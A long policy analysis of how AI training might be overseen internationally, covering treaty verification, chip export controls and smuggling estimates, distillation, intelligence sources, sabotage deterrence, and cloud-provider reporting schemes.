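In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspections on the ground. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

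In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) uses this episode to argue that how much doubt a government will tolerate is a political choice. No seismologist had calculated that three inspections were too few and seven were enough. Suppose the instruments had recorded 100 ambiguous tremors in a year, one of them a bomb. Three random inspections would have had a 3% chance of finding it, and seven a 7% chance. Neither gives much assurance alone. In practice inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors, but the odds of finding a bomb still don't determine how many inspections are enough. The draft AI treaty's figure of 20 challenge inspections a year is also a political choice.

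Daley's main argument is that inspections could expose secrets. To check that a training run stayed under a threshold, an inspector may need to know how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are running. The same facts would let a rival work out how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Inspecting missile silos causes less trouble because they are large, fixed and separate from ordinary industry. Inspecting for biological weapons causes more, since the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a pathogen, and an inspector may see a company's trade secrets. Data centres fall between the two because they are big industrial sites, but forbidden and permitted work can share the same chips.

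AI that can spot a forbidden run in monitoring data can also work out from harmless-looking records how often a laboratory experiments or how reliable a country's computing capacity is. The inspected state also has to worry about what a rival could learn from stored data with the tools of ten years from now, so it hands over less. That leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use the doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks need more access, which renews the worry about spying. The uncertainties that opponents cite can be real. In the test ban debate, they correctly pointed out that a large underground cavity can muffle an explosion, but then assumed that it would be easy to arrange.

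*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It finds that states could verify many kinds of agreement, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that training across many sites will lose almost no efficiency and that inspectors will have to check sensitive military and intelligence work. States could verify an agreement to pool AI resources today. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could with about five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to verify.

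Their proposal for data centres also answers part of Daley's objection. States would install narrow-purpose checking hardware in data centres. They would build a separate data centre, which both sides had examined and trusted, to run the checks on sensitive records without passing the records on. This is close to what Daley calls filterability, which means that inspectors learn whether a state complied and very little else. Daley considers filterability unproven against a hostile government. Baker and colleagues give reasons for caution, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found during 2024 in the protective features of its own and a competitor's chips.

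Harack and colleagues disagree with Daley less than it seems, because they mostly ask what states could build, while Daley asks what states would accept. If the checking hardware worked as planned, the loop Daley describes would be much weaker, because a state could give more assurance without revealing more secrets. But an agreement signed in the next year or two could not count on that hardware and would have to rely on inspectors, cameras and interviews, the methods most likely to expose secrets. That is a good reason to start the engineering before the negotiations. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods for a nuclear test ban before the treaty that used them, and warns that there isn't that much time for AI.

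### What keeps a member in, and what might bring in the others

The deterrence condition for companies also applies to states, but a state that cheats doesn't face a fine. It would mainly lose the agreement itself, including the other members' restraint, the inspections that reassure it about them, and its access to chips. If a government thinks it has an even chance of getting caught, and that getting caught would end the agreement, it has reason to comply only while the agreement is worth more than twice what it could gain by cheating. A breakthrough that seemed likely to give it a lasting lead could change that calculation within months, even if inspections were working properly.

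A reporting duty constrains a member state only while that state wants the agreement to last. North Korea joined the NPT, refused a special inspection in 1993, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Its weapons programme continued despite sanctions. The INF Treaty had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. In both cases, reports and inspections still gave other states early evidence that something was wrong.

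Scher and colleagues try to make leaving the treaty difficult by requiring a departing member to give 12 months' notice and to remove or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. A government leaving to build stronger AI would be unlikely to comply. They mention firmer arrangements, such as switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several members keep renewing a licence. These would still bind a government that later changed its mind, but it would have to accept them beforehand, and many governments would see them as a danger to their own security.

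Rules for policing private actors are less fragile than rules that limit governments themselves. A government that no longer wants to limit itself may still want to know which companies on its territory are training large models, for reasons of tax, crime or national defence. A member could in principle leave the treaty and keep its domestic reporting rule.

None of this applies to states that refuse to join, and bringing them in is a job for diplomacy. The most important holdouts are those that host many chips or could buy them. The draft treaty mainly offers them the right to own and make AI chips under supervision, while non-party states would normally be unable to buy any. A non-party state could still rent monitored chips in a member country, and negotiators could keep that access open as a courtesy or threaten to withdraw it. Formal membership may not always be necessary. Taiwan, where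 TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, is not a party to the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for AI.

The NPT shows which states such a bargain might attract. It has 191 parties, many of which wanted civilian nuclear technology and had no plans for a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would probably attract states that mainly want AI services and be least likely to attract those that hope for a military advantage.

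A treaty's effect depends mainly on the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up.

Contacts between the United States and China have produced little that an overseer could use. The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement involved reporting training runs. In August 2026 Daley still had to treat an agreement to declare large training runs as hypothetical, and in November the United States tightened its rules on chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies.

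A smaller agreement might be possible sooner. Daley's example is a requirement to declare any training run above a set size in advance, with no limit on how large the run may be. Scher and colleagues include something similar in an early stage of their plan, alongside hotlines and confidential yearly disclosures about the most consequential AI systems. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. This made both sides less likely to mistake a test for an attack, without requiring either to give up any missiles.

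Notice of this kind appeals most to governments that fear being surprised more than they hope to surprise others. Daley expects a country that is behind to welcome it, but a country that is ahead and believes its lead could become permanent would have good reason to refuse.

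## Export controls and intelligence for actors that will not report

A state that stays out of a treaty won't tell an overseer what it is training, and neither will a criminal group that ignores domestic law. Export controls and intelligence work without their consent. Export controls place the legal duty on the seller, which limits how many chips these actors can get. Governments can use intelligence to find out what they are doing with the chips they have and decide how to respond.

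### Limiting the stock of chips

A company that wants to sell advanced AI chips to China needs a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which can refuse. The American rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. These controls can work even if the buyer signs nothing, admits no inspectors and doesn't fear American fines, because the threat of a fine only has to deter the supplier, which usually has a large business to protect.

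The United States has controlled exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. It also restricts exports of chipmaking machines. Epoch AI says this makes it more expensive for China to produce chips at the scale frontier training needs. Chinese chips also run on less reliable software. Epoch AI therefore expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, though they can train on domestic ones at extra cost.

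Export controls restrict new purchases but don't remove the chips a developer already has. Suppose a developer loses all access to new chips while its rivals' stocks grow 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which chip sales have been growing. After one year it has 40% of the compute it would need to keep pace, and after two years 16%. But if it has 24,000 H100s, it can still complete three runs of 10^26 FLOP a year until the hardware wears out, and better algorithms will make each run more productive than the last. Export controls can therefore slow a government or company that wants to lead, but they are poor at keeping anyone below a fixed level of danger.

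Export controls also depend on where the buyer is and who owns it. They do not stop a criminal group from buying chips if it operates from a country with free access to them, unless the group is on a sanctions list.

### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of how much compute gets past the export controls. It estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. At the top of the interval, China would have got more compute from smugglers than from legal imports and its own factories combined.

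Epoch AI reached this figure by two methods. The diversion method counts chips leaving the legal supply chain. Researchers collected allegations from indictments and news reports in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of that comes from the alleged diversion of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro (about 141,000) and the apparent gap between the chips the cloud firm Megaspeed imported and those in its data centres (about 111,000). Epoch AI then reduced the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and scaled it up to allow for undetected smuggling.

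A rough version of the sum shows which assumption matters most. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and anything from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips. Taking the middle of each range and adding the smaller cases leaves about 191,000 H100-equivalents. A further allowance of about 20% for inaccurate reporting brings this down to 153,000. The rest depends on the share of smuggling that has come to light:

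| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's own simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain quantity, gives a median of 530,000 for this method and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate.

The resale method starts from sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers must be visible enough to find customers. Reporters from the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplies a range for the number of dealers by a range for each dealer's yearly sales, then adds an estimate for buyers who import chips without a dealer. For example, 75 dealers selling 1,500 chips each would sell about 112,000 a year, and if dealers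 handle 82% of the trade, the total is about 137,000. When Epoch AI uses the full ranges and converts the total for both years to H100-equivalents, it gets a median of 700,000 and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The two results are close, but they are not fully independent. Both rely on journalists, and the same chips can appear in an indictment when they leave the supply chain and in a news report when a dealer sells them. The resale method also takes its ranges from earlier work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 Chinese listings for controlled chips, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. Smuggling very likely runs to hundreds of thousands of chips, but it could have supplied anywhere from a fifth to more than half of China's compute.

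### What a 25% detection rate means

Nobody has measured how often chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's median estimate of 25% draws on estimates for other crimes, about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Its 90% range is 10% to 80%, though one of its notes puts the upper end at 60%. It considers fraud a better comparison than drug smuggling because investigators who identify a chip smuggler can find years of earlier shipments in the records, while customs officers who miss a drug shipment may never learn of it.

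The 25% rate is the wrong number to put into the deterrence condition, which requires detection to end in a penalty. Epoch AI counts a chip as detected if a newspaper has plausibly reported it missing, even if no one faces charges. The rate is also a share of chips rather than of smugglers. Two very large cases dominate the total, so a dealer who moves a few hundred chips might have a much smaller chance of getting caught.

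The Supermicro case shows how long a penalty can take to follow detection. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the company, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to divert its servers to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, an unnamed company in South-east Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. By Epoch AI's conversion, the $510 million in servers amounts to about 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 120-day run of 10^26 FLOP.

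The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Supermicro faces no charges and has cut ties with all three men. The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, about 29 months before the charges became public. A developer could complete seven consecutive 120-day training runs in that time. Penalties that come this late may deter future smugglers, but they can't stop the training run that the chips were for.

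They may not discourage the next smuggler much either, even though the most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison. According to the indictment, as Fortune (2026) describes it, one of the brokers sent Liaw a government press release in August 2025 about the arrest of other chip smugglers. Liaw allegedly replied with crying-face emojis and carried on. If that is true, the co-founder of a listed company, with a lot to lose, knew that the authorities were arresting people and still thought the trade was worth the risk. This is only one case, though, and anyone the arrests did deter would not appear in an indictment.

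### Whether leaky controls still help

An export control may cost a country a good deal of money even if it fails to keep chips out and lets through a third of the country's compute. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At $30,000 a chip, the 24,000 H100s for a 10^26 run would cost $720 million from the manufacturer and between $1.1 billion and $1.4 billion from smugglers. The extra few hundred million dollars would stop most intermediate actors but would be unlikely to stop a government.

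Chip quantities are better evidence than chip prices that export controls have delayed Chinese developers. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. OpenAI alone used 1.7 million, and the five largest American owners had more than 14 million in total. Chinese developers have plenty of money and skilled staff, so it is hard to explain a gap that large without the controls. But the controls don't account for all of it, because China itself restricted imports of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with American rules, after the US government allowed sales again in July 2025.

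Changes in smuggling are also a poor guide to how well the authorities enforce the rules. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because Washington banned the H20 for a few months, which gave buyers more reason to smuggle. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS has considered licences for chips such as the more powerful H200 case by case since January 2026, whereas it used to presume refusal. If smuggling falls this year, the cause may be better enforcement or an easier legal route. An overseer should therefore judge the controls by the total compute the target has from all sources.

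### Closing the rental route

The estimate of 660,000 leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Renting was mostly legal because BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

A related gap opened in May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip sales. Quartz (2026) reports that this raised the question of whether Chinese companies had been buying Nvidia's best chips through foreign subsidiaries. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that sales to such subsidiaries needed a licence, but told genuine data centre operators that they did not have to shut down existing services.

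The rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies, which took effect on 19 November 2026, directly addresses renting. It applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Renting that many for 120 days would cost about $6.4 million and, at 40% utilisation, provide about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's training threshold. The rule therefore reaches well into the range of intermediate actors, much further down than any reporting rule now in force.

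According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for American companies. BIS added these five countries because it saw a risk that buyers there would pass chips on. Public comments are open until 19 January, and the firm advises companies to consider commenting on the limit and on how BIS adds up linked data centres.

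Chinese developers expect to feel the effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot who say that its major releases could come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas compute. The sources are unnamed, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has a reason to stress the damage. But data centres in the region have begun to approach American customers to replace Chinese ones, which is consistent with the claim.

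It also shows the limit of such a control. A company that releases a new model every year has slowed down, but it is still training and still doesn't report. Some companies will also adapt. Z.ai says its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4, released in November, performs as well as models three or four times its size because of a more efficient design.

### Distillation

A developer can also get some of the benefit of a large training run without owning the chips used for it. In distillation, the developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Export controls don't close this route, because the large training run already took place on someone else's chips, which don't have to cross a border. A training compute threshold may not catch it either, since the developer's model can reach a given level of ability with less compute than the original needed.

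In July 2026 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale to build Kimi K3 and of changing how it accessed the model to avoid detection, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Kratsios accepted that distillation can be legitimate but objected to what he called covert theft. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) also reports that officials warned that only some forms of distillation could violate intellectual property protections.

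Nobody outside these companies knows how much of the Chinese models' quality comes from distillation. The best evidence is from Z.ai, whose next flagship model, GLM-5.5, missed its planned release in November. One person familiar with the company told The Business Times that this was partly because American companies had improved their safeguards against distillation. The new chip rule could delay the model further, into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as suddenly under pressure from both chip restrictions and distillation safeguards.

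Distillation probably replaces some compute and makes the rest go further, since blocking it held up a flagship model, yet the same companies are still anxious about chips. Restricting chips alone would therefore probably cause less delay than one would estimate from chip numbers. The companies that sell access to the strongest models are better placed than customs officers to deal with distillation, because anyone who distils a model has to become a customer first, and customers leave payment records and patterns of use.

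### What intelligence can find

A government can use export controls to estimate how many chips a country could have, but not to learn who is using them or for what. The newsletter ChinaTalk argues in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that Washington cannot know how China uses its compute without something like a know-your-customer scheme, and hopes that the government at least keeps a credible secret estimate of the total.

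Intelligence services would build such a picture from financial, human and technical sources, whose strengths differ depending on whether the target is a state or a criminal group.

| Source | On a state programme | On a criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial: payments, company registers, customs data | Finds purchases abroad and the firms that make them, but little of what the state spends at home | Often the best lead, because the group has to pay a cloud provider or a seller |
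| Human: recruited insiders, defectors, informants | Can reveal what a project is for, but takes years and sometimes produces inventions | Members who face prison have a reason to talk, though small groups are hard to enter |
| Technical: satellites, intercepted messages, access to computers | Finds large sites and follows construction; interception may show what they are for | Satellites are nearly useless; intercepted messages can expose the whole group |

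Weapons programmes offer some evidence of how well intelligence can detect hidden projects. In about 2005, American analysts noticed an unidentified building in satellite images of a desert valley in Syria. They could not tell what it was until 2007, when they obtained photographs from inside it that showed a nearly complete nuclear reactor. An AI data centre would be similarly hard to identify from satellite images, but an insider could quickly tell analysts what it was.

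Suppliers are often easier to penetrate than the programmes they supply. American and British services had sources inside Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear supply network, and in October 2003 they had a ship stopped that was carrying uranium centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. The same approach suits chips, because even a secretive state has to deal with dealers, shippers and data centre engineers who work for money. In the Supermicro case, investigators obtained the defendants' messages to each other.

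Human sources can also mislead. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American agencies relied on an Iraqi defector who described mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist. If a government bombed or sanctioned a rival over a suspected AI training run that turned out to be a weather model, it would do lasting damage to any hope of an agreement. Intelligence on AI programmes therefore needs at least two independent kinds of source before anyone acts on it.

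Criminal groups are in most ways easier intelligence targets than states, but agencies have to be watching them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had chemists, a factory and, by some estimates, assets of around $1 billion when it released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had already killed people with sarin in Matsumoto nine months earlier, yet American agencies had paid it almost no attention. Assets on that scale would make it an intermediate actor today. Once police do investigate criminal groups, they can learn a great deal. From 2019 to 2021 the FBI secretly ran an encrypted phone service called ANOM, which sold some 12,000 devices to criminals, and police forces used the messages to arrest more than 800 people.

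Financial data is more useful to investigators for checking a suspicion about a rented training run than for forming one. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $2 million. A payment of that size to a cloud firm from a company with no staff or history looks odd to a bank by itself, but much less odd among the thousands of ordinary start-ups that also spend heavily on compute before they have any revenue.

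A government's response to a finding depends on the target. Against a criminal group, it can make arrests and seize the chips if it can produce evidence in court without exposing its source. Against a state, it can raise the matter privately, share the evidence with allies, add the buyers to a sanctions list or intercept shipments. If none of this works and the programme looks dangerous enough, the government's remaining option is to use force.

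### Deterring rival states by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, turned that last possibility into a strategy. They propose discouraging rival states from racing to build dominant AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt, and keeping rogue actors, such as terrorists, from getting the means.

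Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this relationship between states Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each state holds back from trying to control the others through AI because it expects that its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. The rivals might begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then openly attack power plants and cooling, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this position, since data centres are large, fragile and hard to defend. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on which projects would provoke an attack, making the steps of escalation clear, and building data centres away from cities.

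The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. But nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, while sabotage of an AI project would have to come before the dangerous event, based on a judgement about what the project might become. A state could attack what its rival considered an ordinary commercial model, or miss a decisive advance because it came from a better algorithm at a site analysts had known about for years. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that big AI projects are hard to keep secret because they have thousands of employees and poor security against foreign spies. That is true of the leading American companies today, but it would be less true of a small military programme or a heavily automated one.

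Distributed training also weakens the threat. If a 120-day run uses ten equal sites and an attack destroys one, the other nine could finish the run about 13 days late, as long as the software can handle the loss. An attacker could instead affect all the sites at once by attacking the software that coordinates them or corrupting the data they exchange, but that takes much better access than cutting a power line.

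Even successful sabotage usually delays a programme rather than ending it. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed around 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them within about a year. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its nuclear work into a larger and more secret programme. Suppose a government expects its project to give it a 12-month lead, and thinks there is an even chance of sabotage that would set it back six months. Its expected lead is still nine months, so it will go ahead. The threat deters only if the delay is likely to be about as long as the lead, or if rivals can repeat the attack whenever the project recovers. Defenders of MAIM can reply that a delay of months can decide a close race, and that a state has much less reason to continue once it can no longer surprise its rivals.

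The threat could also make war more likely. A state that fears attack will bury, scatter and hide its data centres. Its rivals, seeing that they are losing the ability to sabotage it, may strike while they still can. Even a covert attack on a nuclear power's territory could lead to retaliation far beyond AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that escalation is a risk, so they put the least violent measures first. They argue that a race without such restraint would be worse, because the losers would face domination by the winner or an AI that nobody controls.

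That last argument is a strong reason to prepare for sabotage and to tell a rival so quietly, but a weaker reason to rely on sabotage. As a threat against a state that has refused every agreement, MAIM can affect chips the state already has, which export controls cannot. But it needs much better intelligence than a reporting rule does, it is untested, and its failure would be most dangerous in a crisis.

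Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose keeping AI chips from rogue actors by handling them like the ingredients of nuclear or chemical weapons. Governments would track every high-end chip, check that it stays with its lawful owner, and build in features that stop it from working elsewhere. Current controls fall far short of this. A 120-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 2,400 H100s, less than 0.4% of what smugglers have probably moved into China, so a group with money and the right contacts could get enough smuggled chips. Tracking individual chips, which those export controls never did, should reduce smuggling. But even perfect tracking would not stop a group from downloading a capable open model, which takes very little compute to run, or from stealing a better one. The proposal therefore also includes stronger protection for the weights of dangerous models, but no one can recall weights that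 are already public.

### When to stop relying on reports

An overseer can use the deterrence condition to decide when to hand an actor over to export control and intelligence officials. If the actor would not report even when certain of being caught and facing every penalty, the overseer should hand it over immediately. If certain detection would make the actor report, the overseer should keep it under the reporting rule and spend money on finding it. Intelligence officials may still help by telling the regulator where to send a letter.

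Before turning to export controls and intelligence for an actor, the overseer should check whether the actor's supplier or landlord has more to lose, because requiring one of them to report may be enough. If it is unclear how much the actor itself has to lose, the overseer should send it a direct notice with a deadline. If the actor does not answer by then, the overseer can treat it as one that will not report.

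The choice of instrument depends on how many more chips an actor needs. Export controls are the first choice against actors that must buy or rent many more to reach their goal, which include most non-party states and the companies that train models for them. These controls do little against actors that already have enough chips or need only a few thousand, so criminal groups and state programmes that already have their chips require intelligence work instead. Police can deal with the criminal groups, and sabotage makes no sense against a private group whose members a government could arrest. With a state, diplomats should use what intelligence finds before anyone considers sabotage.

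Export licences could give some developers that don't report now a reason to start. Moonshot doesn't have to report its training runs to the US government and may never do so, but it sells to customers abroad and badly wants to keep its overseas compute. BIS could make regular reports a condition of a licence for the data centres that serve it. The government would then get some of the information a reporting rule was meant to provide, and Moonshot would have a reason to keep supplying it.

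## Reporting rules that reach intermediate actors

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds by simulation that a developer could split training runs that exceed existing legal thresholds across sites too small to require registration, at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the run. Rahman thinks the extra cost currently deters developers but might not if rules became much stricter. This matters most for intermediate actors. Many have enough to lose that they would file a report if they expected the authority to notice a missing one, so most of the remedies try to make such runs easier to detect.

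### Customer checks that add up across providers

Most intermediate actors rent their chips from cloud providers, whose billing records already show how many chips each customer uses, of which type, and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these records as usable for oversight today, and know-your-customer checks as needing some engineering but no new research. Executive Order 14110 provided for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud providers, but President Trump revoked the order when the Commerce Department had only proposed the detailed rules.

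Ansari describes a scheme by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which a provider keeps a running total of each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code, and issues a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold. The scheme works for customers who stay with one provider. For customers who use several, *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes that providers report large jobs to a central body, which would combine the reports.

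Suppose four related companies each rent H100s from a different provider, and a regulator is enforcing the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

1. Each provider bills its customer for about 1.75 million chip-hours, or $5.2 million at $2.95 an hour. At 40% utilisation that is 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the threshold, so no provider has any reason to think a reportable run is under way.
2. Each provider's customer check shows that the same holding company owns the customer. The customer has also passed a reporting floor of, say, 10^24 FLOP, so the provider sends the central body the owner's identifier, the chip type, the chip-hours and the dates.
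3. The central body groups the reports by ultimate owner and adds them up. The total is 10^25 FLOP.
4. The regulator writes to the holding company and asks whether the four jobs trained one model.

The regulator can spot a possible breach only by combining the four companies' records, and even the combined record doesn't prove one. The law counts the compute used for a single model, but the companies may have trained four separate models or used the chips to serve customers. The regulator also has to guess at utilisation. The same chip-hours come to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.25 × 10^25 at 50%, so the regulator should start asking questions well before its estimate reaches the threshold.

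The reporting floor has to be much lower than the threshold, or none of the four providers would have reported. But a floor of 10^24 FLOP covers every customer who spends about $2 million on chips, including many firms that only run finished models.

Seferis and Fist expect fewer than ten cloud providers to be capable of frontier training, which makes combining their reports easy. This assumption suits frontier companies better than intermediate actors, because a run at the EU threshold needs only about 2,400 H100s, which many more providers can supply. A reporting duty for intermediate actors would have to cover mid-sized cloud firms, which have fewer staff to carry it out.

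They also assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, and they count their method as a success if it forces the developer to take three years or more, because the model would be out of date by then. An intermediate actor may be happy with an out-of-date model, so the central body should probably add up several years of compute use for this tier.

Customer checks don't cover anyone who trains on their own hardware, and the checks rely on accurate ownership records. If a customer names a false owner and the provider believes it, the central body will add the job to the wrong owner's total.

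### False alarms and private data

Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Using it to sort the reports automatically could still produce mostly false alarms if large training runs are rare. Suppose 1,000 owners pass the reporting floor in a year, of whom 20 did large training runs and the rest ran finished models or did something else. If the software is right 95% of the time about both groups, it will flag 19 of the 20 and 49 of the other 980, so fewer than three in ten flags will be correct. Nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who are trying to mislead it, and Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for methods that use power consumption alone.

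Flagging 49 innocent companies is a nuisance if the regulator only sends them letters, but it would probably end the scheme if the regulator cut them off.

Banks report too much when a rule asks them to report whatever looks suspicious, because they risk a penalty for missing something and almost nothing for over-reporting. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023, far more than investigators could follow up. Cloud providers would face the same incentive, which is a good reason to require reports at a fixed number of chip-hours instead.

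The combined record would be commercially sensitive because it would show how much compute each company bought and when. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers use identifiers instead of legal names. To match records, all four providers in the example must use the same identifier for the same owner. They could derive it from the company's registration number and a secret key. Without the key, anyone with a list of companies could match the identifiers to names, since registration numbers are public. The central body could then look up a name only when an owner's total came close to the threshold, and delete the other records after a few years. The law should also specify who else may see the records, because a company that expects them to reach the tax authorities or a rival's lawyers has more reason to give a false owner.

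### Cloud providers abroad

Seferis and Fist consider reporting technically easy. They see cross-border coordination as the main difficulty, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a body and a procedure. Without such an agreement, a regulator sees only part of an owner's total compute. If two of the four providers in the example were in countries that didn't share reports, the regulator would see 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold.

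An overseer can do part of this without a treaty. A developer that puts a model on the EU market must file the report wherever it trained the model, so the legal duty already applies abroad and only a way to check compliance is missing. A data centre in Malaysia that wants American chips might agree to check its customers and report on them as a condition of supply. This would extend the indirect exposure that the November export rule uses.

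Governments have also pushed each other to require customer checks. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks elsewhere then look harder at customers from those countries. Chip suppliers could likewise look harder at data centres in countries with weak customer checks. That pressure would have little effect on a country that makes its own chips, and it would be unfair to honest firms in a country whose government was slow to act.

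### A structuring offence

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Splitting up transactions to avoid those reports, known as structuring, has been a crime since 1986, even when the money was legally obtained. The maximum sentence is five years, or ten in aggravated cases.

A similar offence for compute would apply to anyone who divides a training run to hide it from the regulator. Dividing a run doesn't remove the duty to report it, but the offence would also penalise the people who plan the division and let prosecutors act before the run is finished. A prison sentence would also deter people whose company has no business at risk. Rahman draws the same comparison with banking and suggests that authorities could audit organisations they suspect of undisclosed compute purchases.

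Honest developers would have nothing extra to file, but prosecutors might mistake their ordinary business for structuring. A developer may use several providers because none of them has enough chips free, because prices differ, or because it doesn't want one failure to stop all its work.

The banking offence had this same problem of purpose. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and paid part of it with cashier's cheques for just under $10,000 each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the jury had not had to find that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, so prosecutors now only have to prove that someone meant to avoid the report.

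The tax authorities then used the law against many small businesses that had done nothing else wrong. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax reviewed a sample of seizures and found that the money was legal in about nine in ten of the cases where its source was known. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

Legislators writing a compute offence could avoid much of this by exempting any developer that reports the total compute across a training run, however it splits the run. Prosecutors would still need evidence of intent, such as messages or false ownership papers, and would usually get it only after something else had led them to the case.

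### Registering chips and checking where they are

Rahman recommends four further measures. The table gives Rahman's ratings of how well each would work against non-state actors and against states if governments adopted it, and how much it would burden everyone else.

| Measure | What it involves | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | Owners report each chip they hold, sell or scrap, and chips help prove where they are | High | Medium | Low |
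| Whistleblower awards | Insiders get a share of the penalty | High | Low | Very low |
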